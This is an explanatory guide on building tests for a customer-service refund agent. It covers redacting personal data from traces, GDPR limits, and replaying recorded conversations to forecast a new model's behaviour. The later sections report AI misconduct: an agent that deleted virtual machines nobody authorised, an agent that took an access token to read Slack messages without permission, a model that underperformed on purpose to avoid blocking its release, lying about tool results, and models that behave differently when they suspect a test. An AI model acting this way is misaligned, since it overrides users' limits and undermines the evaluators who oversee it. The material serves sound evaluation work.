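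Where the shop should remove personal data depends on the type of data. No test needs a real access token or card number, so the application should remove those immediately. The shop may need names and order numbers to understand a failure, so it could keep them for 30 days in storage that only a few people can open, and replace them when a case enters the test set. Someone can then check each case individually, which is impossible for 10,000 conversations a month.

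Langfuse also advises searching stored traces for personal data that earlier filters missed. If the amount found rises, one of those filters has probably stopped working.

### What tracing tools record by default

A team may already be storing customers' messages without having decided to. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes message text, tool arguments and tool results opt-in. A team that wants this content can put it in the trace, which the conventions describe as suitable for testing before release, or store it separately and put only a reference in the trace. With separate storage, the shop can give engineers access to timings and errors without showing them conversations.

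The rules also allow a hook, which is code the team writes to edit or upload content before the software records it. The hook should run even for traces that the team's sampling drops. A team that keeps 5% of its traces but uploads messages through the hook could therefore store the messages from every trace.

OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that these conventions now have their own repository. Content capture is still opt-in there, according to TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure.

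Individual tools don't all follow the same policy:

- **Content off.** Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, records durations, model names and tool names but not what the agent reads or writes. Microsoft's AI library for .NET also leaves sensitive data out, as its source file *TelemetryHelpers.cs* shows.
- **Content on.** Sentry's *Data Privacy* explains that its agent monitoring collects prompts, responses, tool arguments and tool results. The package *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* logs prompts and completions, despite having OpenTelemetry in its name. LangSmith, LangChain's tracing product, also records inputs and outputs unless a developer hides them, according to LangChain's *Prevent logging of sensitive data in traces*.

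Defaults can also change between versions. Before version 3.0 of its Python software, Sentry treated model and tool content as personal data and left it out by default. A shop that upgrades could start recording customers' messages without changing any settings. Defaults can also differ between one company's products. Niemi, writing for the search company Elastic, reports that Anthropic's Claude Code hides prompts by default while its Cowork product includes full details.

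Built-in filters cover only part of a trace. Sentry's filter removes email addresses, card numbers, international bank account numbers, US Social Security numbers and one type of access token from AI content, but its list doesn't include names, postal addresses or phone numbers. The filter in Mastra, a framework for building agents, is on by default and looks for 15 field names such as `password` (Scanlon, 2026, *Introducing Sensitive Data Redaction for Mastra Observability*). It would probably miss a password that a customer typed into a message. LangChain's rule-based filter searches only ten levels deep in nested data by default, so a name at the eleventh level would stay.

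The shop can test its setup by running the agent with a made-up customer name, card number and identity code. It should put these in a message, a deeply nested tool result and a file name, then search the stored trace for each value.

### How well software finds personal data

The simplest method is pattern matching, which looks for text with a known shape, such as an email address. It is fast, but it handles names poorly because they have no fixed shape. One of LangChain's sample patterns matches any two capitalised words in a row as a name. It would remove the brand from a complaint about a Russell Hobbs kettle but miss "maria lopez" because it is in lower case. Another sample pattern matches any run of 13 to 16 digits as a card number, so it would also remove a 13-digit parcel number. LangChain warns that the samples aren't exhaustive and need testing.

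Entity recognition uses a trained model to label names by their context. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared it with pattern matching on 100 invented résumés containing 900 personal values. Every system had the résumé owner's identity in advance. Pattern matching missed 100 values (11%), all of them names of people listed as references. Three designs that added entity recognition missed none.

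That perfect score is weak evidence that the software would work as well on messier data. The résumés all had the same layout and used only five names for references, so the software repeatedly handled the same few cases. The researchers also had to add a list of words to ignore, because the model labelled "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. The shop would need a similar list for its brands.

Speed is a minor concern for short texts. The fastest design with entity recognition took about 13 milliseconds per résumé, compared with about nine seconds for a typical language model call. But the résumés averaged only 523 characters. If the time grows in proportion to length, a trace 100 times as long would take over a second, so the shop might prefer to run this filter in the background.

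Language models can also redact text, taking more of the context into account. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 varied documents. Leading general-purpose models with tools did best, averaging 0.71 on a measure called R-Score. Small models built to find personal data scored at most 0.58.

The R-Score divides the amount of required redaction a system completes by the number of required items plus penalties for removing harmless text and for redacting ambiguous items untidily. A score of 0.71 therefore doesn't mean that the models missed 29% of the personal data. A system that removed nine of ten required items and two harmless phrases would score 9/12, or 0.75, the same as one that removed only seven and a half items' worth of text and made no other mistakes. The shop should count missed items, which harm customers, separately from wrongly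 removed ones, which harm the test.

Some of the remaining error comes from disagreement about what is private. Brynjólfsson and colleagues also asked 85 people to redact documents. These participants agreed with the benchmark on 89% of the items labeled always sensitive, but on only 48% of the items whose sensitivity depended on context. The shop therefore has to write its own rules for questions that no off-the-shelf tool can settle, such as whether an order number is private.

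A model that rewrites a whole conversation, rather than marking words to remove, can make it read naturally. But it might also clarify odd phrasing from the customer that may have caused the failure. *PRvL* (2025), a study of language models as redactors, notes that a model's output can reveal private information indirectly or through invented text.

### Identifying people without their names

Removing every name doesn't make a conversation anonymous. In 2006 AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters from the *New York Times* identified one woman from searches about her town and people with her surname.

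AI has made this kind of detective work much cheaper. In 2026, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used AI agents with web access to identify Hacker News users from their posts, and some participants in interviews that Anthropic had published without names. A shop's conversations usually contain less personal detail than years of posts, but a customer who orders 40 kettles for the only hotel on an island is still easy to identify.

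*RedacBench* (2026) tests for this risk by checking what a strong model can still infer from redacted text. According to the paper, if the model fails to infer the private details, a leak is less likely but not mathematically ruled out. The shop could run a similar test by giving a model the redacted case and asking who the customer might be, where they live and what they do for a living.

Cutting a test case down often protects people better than redacting it, because a detail that isn't in the test can't identify anyone. The kettle test didn't need the customer's question about a parcel, and the shop had already removed it to make the test simpler.

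### Substitutes that keep the fault

In the earlier example of a wrong refund, the customer complained about order 4417, a kettle, but the agent refunded order 4471, a toaster. The failure is a mismatch between two numbers, so the choice of replacement decides whether it survives:

| Replacement | Customer's order | Order refunded | Can a reader see the error? | Could an agent repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
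| None | 4417 | 4471 | Yes | Yes |
| Same token for every order | `ORDER` | `ORDER` | No | No |
| Numbered placeholders | `ORDER_1` | `ORDER_2` | Yes | Unlikely |
| Random numbers | 9052 | 3386 | Yes | Unlikely |
| Each digit replaced consistently | 6628 | 6682 | Yes | Yes |

Replacing different order numbers with a single token makes the wrong refund look correct. This can easily happen by accident. One of LangChain's sample rules replaces every identifier in a common long format with the same token, so a shop whose order numbers use that format couldn't see the mismatch in any trace.

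Numbered placeholders are enough for reading traces because they show that the two orders differ, but testing a new agent requires realistic values. The last row replaces every 4 with 6, every 1 with 2 and every 7 with 8, which preserves the format and the similarity between the orders. The test database has to contain both 6628 and 6682, or the agent can't make the original mistake. The shop should choose new digits for each case and then delete the substitution key, because anyone who has it can recover the real numbers.

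Placeholders can also create a mismatch. The system that Yashwant and colleagues tested gives "Andre Kowalczyk" and "Andre" different numbers, as if they were two people. If the shop used such a system and a customer signed a message with only a first name, a careful agent might refuse the refund because the name doesn't match the order.

Other details need similar care:

- Dates should all move by the same number of days, so that a return on day 29 stays inside a 30-day window.
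- Amounts should stay on the same side of any limit in the policy.
- Invented email addresses should use a domain reserved for examples, such as example.com, so that a test can't write to a real person by mistake.
- A photo needs a staged replacement or a thorough check, because a text filter won't see the address on a parcel label.

Simple tokens work well enough when the evaluation doesn't depend on the values they replace. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tested a method for identifying which agent in a group produced which text. Replacing names and email addresses with general labels barely changed the method's accuracy in most settings, but lowered it slightly in two of the more complex ones.

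### Checking that the test still fails

*AI Evals* advises teams to check that edits to a trace preserve the behaviour they want to evaluate. For a test made from a failure, this means running the original version of the agent on the redacted case. If the agent no longer fails in the same way, the shop should reject the case.

The redacted test has to reproduce the same failure. An agent that sees `ORDER_1` in a message might treat the order number as invalid and refuse to help. The task would then fail because of the redaction. For the kettle test, the grader should therefore look for a refund without an identity check, not just a failed run. The shop should also confirm that the reference solution still passes.

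One failure in ten trials isn't always enough to show that a redacted case still works as a test. Suppose the original agent skips the check 30% of the time, but redaction lowers this to 5%. Ten trials would include at least one failure 40% of the time, so the shop might accept a test that rarely triggers the fault. Running each case 50 times would make the difference clear, with about 15 failures for the original and two or three for the redacted version. At five cents a trial, the 100 trials would cost $5. The original case should run in the restricted environment because it still contains the customer's data.

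If the failure disappears, the shop can restore one detail at a time, still in that environment, until the failure returns. Perhaps the agent trusted the customer because the colleague they named really works there. The substitute name then has to belong to an invented employee on the test's staff list.

The shop has to finish these checks before it deletes the raw trace and while the old model is still available.

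### Purpose, consent and retention under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to any shop that offers goods to people in the EU, and it covers all information about an identifiable person. If the shop keeps a key that links `ORDER_1` to order 4417, the redacted trace is still personal data. Deleting the key helps, but the trace is anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the customer from what remains.

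The law restricts the use of data for purposes incompatible with the original one. A customer messages the shop to get a refund, so before using that message to test software, the shop needs to explain this use in its privacy notice and have a legal basis for it. That basis could be the customer's consent, or the shop's legitimate interest in a reliable agent if the customer's interests don't outweigh it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) replayed ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow their data to be used to improve OpenAI's models. Relying on consent can make the test less representative, because customers who agree may use the agent differently from those who don't.

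The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. This makes it harder to re-grade old runs when a judge changes, or to compare today's agent with last year's. A reasonable compromise is to delete raw traces after 30 days but keep a smaller sample for longer, with the personal data replaced. If that sample isn't truly anonymous, it needs a deletion date too.

### When a customer asks for deletion

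A customer can ask the shop to erase their data, and the shop normally has one month to respond. Some data is exempt. For example, tax law may require the shop to keep its record of the refund, but that doesn't justify keeping the conversation as a test.

Version control makes personal data hard to delete because it preserves history. If the shop deletes the kettle test from its Git repository, the customer's message remains in earlier commits. Removing it means rewriting history, which changes the identifier of each later commit. Past test results would then refer to commits that no longer exist, and developers might still have the message in their own copies.

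The shop can avoid most of this by putting only fully substituted cases in Git. If it has to keep a case that could identify someone, it should store the case elsewhere and commit only a reference, so that it can later delete the case without rewriting Git history. It also needs a protected list of which trace each test came from, because otherwise it can't find the tests made from a particular customer's conversation. When it looks for those tests, it should also check their variants, examples in a judge's prompt, experts' notes and the traces that CI saved.

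After the deletion, the shop can no longer run the whole old test set. It should record the removal without repeating the task's contents, and compare versions on the remaining tasks. Old totals can stay, since a count such as 42 passes out of 50 doesn't identify anyone.

A team also needs to be able to delete data held by its tracing vendor. In *Urgent Need for Ability to DELETE Agent SDK Traces from Org Data*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that they could find no way to delete traces that had recorded sensitive data by mistake. OpenAI may have added a way since then, but a team should try deleting an invented customer's trace before sending real ones to any vendor.

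### When the traces can't be kept

Some companies can't store conversations, or can't show them to the people who build the agent. *AI Evals* recommends looking first for real data that the team may inspect, such as conversations from test users or from customers who agree to share them. The next choice is to work with experts who already have access. A medical research assistant could show clinicians the evidence for each claim, and their corrections during normal work would reveal the assistant's mistakes. Redacted traces come after that, and synthetic data is the last resort.

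A company that sells an agent to hospitals could apply the second idea by running its graders inside each hospital's systems. Hospital staff would review the flagged runs, and only totals would leave the hospital, such as 12 failures of one type in 800 runs. The company would have to hide very small totals and limit written comments, which can easily contain a patient's details.

To write a synthetic case, one person describes the failure without using the customer's words, such as "The customer says they gave a colleague the identity code yesterday, and the agent pays without a new check." A developer who has never seen the trace then writes a message and a test database from that description. The original agent should still fail the new case. If it doesn't, the description is missing something important.

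For a larger set, *AI Evals* suggests listing the ways requests can differ and writing about 20 combinations by hand. The shop might vary the excuse, the product and the customer's mood. A model can then add more combinations and turn each into a message. Doing this in two separate steps makes the messages less repetitive. These cases can test known faults, but they can't show how often a fault occurs with real customers.

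Aggregate analysis can limit how much personal data analysts see. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a model to extract features such as the topic from each conversation, then groups similar conversations. A model summarizes each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio then drops groups with too few users or conversations and checks the summaries for any private details that remain. Analysts see the groups instead of the conversations.

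The minimum group size protects individuals but hides rare problems. If only 20 of the shop's 10,000 monthly conversations contain a promise it can't keep, a minimum of 50 would exclude them. A common pattern, such as hundreds of customers claiming they had already proved their identity, would still appear. The shop could write synthetic cases from that summary and check whether its current agent still asks for a new code.

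## Testing a new version on recorded production contexts

A team can also test a new version of its agent on redacted traces, without writing an expected answer for each one. In replay, the team takes a conversation between a customer and the old version, cuts it off before one of the agent's replies, and has the new version reply instead. As with a dataset, the team gets results before release, but the requests come from real customers in their usual proportions.

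Suppose the shop wants to move its refund agent to a new model. It draws 2,000 recorded conversations at random, cuts each one off after a customer's message, and collects the new model's replies. The shop can grade these replies with the same code checks and judges it uses on live runs.

Replay usually covers only one reply per conversation, because the customer's later messages were responses to the old version. If the new version asks for an identity code where the old one didn't, the customer's next recorded message won't contain a code. The recording also preserves the old version's mistakes, so the new version may have to deal with a promise it wouldn't have made. That is realistic for conversations already open on the day of the switch, but less so for those the new version handles from the start.

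### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI published a large study of replay, which it calls Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps:

1. **Sample.** Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message. The part kept is called the prefix.
2. **Generate.** Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
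3. **Audit.** Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Estimate.** Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each, and count. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its live rate.
5. **Check.** After release, run the same graders on live replies and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step shows whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was.

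The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours, including harassment, sexual content and lying about tool results. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses. If the shop left out conversations with attachments, its test would omit every complaint that included a photo of a broken kettle.

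GPT-5 Thinking graded both the replayed and the live replies. If it missed half the lies in each set, the forecast could still match the live rate. A match is therefore evidence that replay resembles live use, but it doesn't show that the grader is accurate.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared replay with OpenAI's usual tests of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes (92%) in which a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, and the difficult prompts predicted seven (54%). The 13 changes come from three releases and include only the kinds of disallowed content that both methods measured.

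Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremism. The prompts produced no extremism failures in any of the models, so they couldn't show a change, and the researchers counted each tie as a wrong prediction. Without extremism, replay would score nine out of ten and the difficult prompts seven out of ten. These scores cover only large changes, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes, replay was right 20 times (74%) and the difficult prompts 16 times (59%).

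A simpler method is to assume that every rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better overall. The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising the live results would be if the forecast were true:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, and K of the N live replies showed the behaviour. A lower loss is better. Some of the largest gains and losses came from these behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies:

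| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which a baseline assuming no change would have missed, but its error on fabricated facts cancelled out that advantage. Replay did worse than the baseline overall, mostly because of calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay underestimated the rate of calculator hacking 21-fold, while the baseline would have been off by a factor of about three.

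Replay did better when rates changed a lot. For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the true rate than an assumption of no change. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its forecasts, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. That is accurate enough to warn a team about a threefold increase, but not to confirm a 10% improvement.

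OpenAI registered the forecasts in the table on 20 April 2026, after GPT-5.4 came out. They replaced a set it had registered on 6 March, before the release and before it improved the replay system. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until 21 April, so the results couldn't have influenced the new forecasts. The original forecasts didn't beat the assumption of no change either.

There is less evidence that replay can find new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. They note that this is only one example, and a fairly common behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, although weighted sampling might let it measure rarer behaviours.

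### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the live product or because users' requests have changed. To separate the two, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations as well as on those from GPT-5.2. Write r(A→B) for the rate when model A replies to prefixes from model B, and r(A) for A's live rate. Then:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)]

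The first factor on the right compares replay with live use for the same model and kind of request, so any difference comes from the environment. The second keeps the model and environment the same, so any difference comes from the requests.

Suppose the shop forecasts a 3% failure rate, but the live rate is 8%. Replaying the new version on its own live conversations gives 4%. The replay environment therefore halved the rate (4/8), and the older requests lowered it by another quarter (3/4). One factor can also raise the rate while the other lowers it, so a forecast may be accurate only because the two errors cancel out.

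In OpenAI's study, the environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies through different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected. Their result may not apply to a release that adds a major new ability, because people may start asking for different things.

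They also found that a behaviour's rate typically varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes to system prompts may have caused some of this variation, but the finding suggests replaying the most recent conversations available.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares one replay with another to reduce the effect of the environment. Suppose the shop's old version fails in 4% of live runs but only 3% of replays, and the new version fails in 4.5% of replays. The failure rate in replays has risen by 50%, which implies a live rate of about 6% for the new version if the environment affects both versions equally. Comparing the new version's 4.5% with the old version's live rate of 4% would suggest a much smaller rise.

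OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay system since making them. A team that wants to check its forecasts has to keep the old replay software and graders until it has the live results.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may follow rules more carefully than it would with real customers, or it may take less care because nothing seems to be at stake.

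To measure how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise tests, the researchers showed separate copies of the model complete runs and asked whether each came from real use. The copies classed 5.4% of real runs and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with between 99% and 100% of runs from traditional evaluations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The real runs that the copies mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

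A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working. The copies classed every SWE-bench run as a test, but a monitor reading the model's reasoning in those runs found no mention that its alignment was being tested. In tests designed to tempt the model into scheming, the monitor found such mentions in 27% of runs.

OpenAI also tracks a broader behavior called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might grade, reward or monitor its work. An agent that checks a customer's identity only because a monitor might notice is metagaming, even if it believes the customer is real. OpenAI found metagaming in 29% of SWE-bench runs, 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones.

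The shop's dataset score therefore describes how the agent behaves when it can probably tell that it is being tested. This matters less when the score measures ability, because suspecting a test won't help the agent find the right order. An agent could still underperform deliberately. OpenAI's o3 did so in about 11% of runs of an artificial test in which it learned that a high score would block its release, but a refund test doesn't give the agent a reason like that.

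The risk is greater for rules that the agent can follow but might ignore, such as the identity check. If the agent never skips the check in 500 test refunds but skips it in 1% of live ones, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The agent may have recognised the tests, or the tests may be easier than real requests. To find out which, the shop can run each task in two forms, one with obvious clues that it is a test and one without, and compare the results. Even a customer's email address at example.com could be a clue. Addresses at a domain the shop owns would look more realistic without the risk of emailing a stranger.

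### When recorded tool results stop fitting

Replay is harder for agents than for chatbots because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. Suppose the old refund agent looked up order 4417 and paid $38 without checking the customer's identity. The new version calls `verify_identity` first, but the recording has no result for that call. If the new version then tries to refund $30, the recorded "Request accepted" doesn't apply, because it was the response to the $38 refund. Less of the recording is usable as the new version's tool calls diverge from the old one's, even when the changes are improvements.

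The shop can solve this by using the stand-in tools from its test set, loaded with a copy of the order records from the time of the conversation. This is practical for three tools, but a coding agent may make hundreds of calls to files, websites and internal services, and nobody can recreate all of those systems as they were at the time.

Letting the new version use real systems during a replay would be dangerous, because it could do damage while repeating a task that someone finished weeks ago. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work.

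### Simulated tools

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model write the tool results. The researchers tested it on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex with GPT-5.4. They gave the simulating model four aids:

- **The original run.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it can get the same result, including any temporary failure. Unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a replay in which every tool works may look too good.
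- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulating model can run many commands on a copy and return the real output.
- **A database of past calls and results.** These show what each tool's responses normally look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulating model can look up what a real call would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the start of a conversation and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates in replay were also close to its rates in real use. This similarity in misbehaviour rates is more important than the judge's results, because a simulated tool output can look real and still be wrong.

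If the shop used a model to simulate `verify_identity`, that model would decide whether each customer passed the check. If it nearly always returned a match, the replay would contain almost no impostors. The shop should keep code stand-ins for identity, orders and payments, and use a model to simulate only tools with varied, low-stakes responses, such as a courier's tracking page.

OpenAI has also compared a replay result with real use of a coding agent. In replay, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously harmful actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of GPT-5.6 Sol. This match is encouraging, but some of the replayed runs came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a team that replays only the old version's runs might predict real use less accurately.

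Simulated tools haven't entirely removed evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models.

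In the same replay, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%. GPT-6 Astra may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed this suspicion, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. However, this check would miss any suspicion a model did not state in its reasoning.

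The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra on hacking tasks in which language models simulated all the tools. The agent often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in the simulation. The institute couldn't tell how much this affected the agent's actions, which included simulated attacks on software outside the task.

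### Shadow runs with read-only tools

In a shadow run, the new version receives a copy of each live request, but only the released version replies to the customer. The new version's tools can read real data but can't change anything, so the shop would replace `issue_refund` with a stand-in that only records the attempt.

| | Replay with stand-ins | Replay with simulated tools | Shadow run |
|---|---|---|---|
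| Requests | Recorded | Recorded | Live |
| Tool results | Code and a copy of the records | Written by a model | Real for reading, stand-ins for changes |
| Main weakness | Stand-ins go out of date | Plausible results can be false | The new version can reach real data |
| Can the team repeat it exactly? | Yes, apart from chance | Only if it saves the tool results | No |

Shadow runs include current customers, slow services and unexpected outages, which a recording may lack. But they take longer to produce evidence. The shop would need about two weeks to collect 500 refunds, while it could replay 1,000 recorded refunds from a month in an afternoon.

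The released version can also interfere with the test. If it refunds the kettle first, the new version will correctly refuse to refund it again. To avoid this, the shop has to give the new version a copy of the records as they were when the request arrived. As in replay, the customer's next message will respond to the released version's reply, so the comparison is fair for only one reply.

Some tools that seem read-only have side effects. The shop's `verify_identity` emails the customer a code, so a shadow run would send each customer a second, confusing code. The shop needs a stand-in for this tool in shadow runs.

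An agent can also do harm by reading data. In one of OpenAI's replays, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The agent took an access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation gave it permission to extract the token. In a shadow run, it would have read real messages. The shop should therefore limit the new version's access to the customer and order in question. OpenAI's tool simulation is safer here because it gives read-only access to the simulating model instead of the new agent.

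The shop would be unwise to skip the gradual rollout after either test, because neither replay nor a shadow run shows how customers respond to the new version.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones, as Sheahan and Carroll did with about 100,000 from WildChat. The main Deployment Simulation study covered three of those models. Its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat, compared with 1.75 when based on recent private conversations. The figure of 3.6 given earlier covers more models but only misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools.

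Some errors were much larger than the average, with about one WildChat forecast in 20 off by a factor of more than 11. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would show less of a given behaviour were right 64% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

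Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag misaligned responses. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, and the two rankings of those models were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. This is surprising because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour such as deception. They suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as invented facts or poorly judged refusals. Changing the judge to o3 barely altered the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out bias towards OpenAI's models.

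WildChat would be a poor basis for choosing the shop's next model. Its errors were far larger for agentic behaviours, and none of its conversations involve the shop's tools or refund policy. A few hundred of the shop's own recorded refunds would be more useful.
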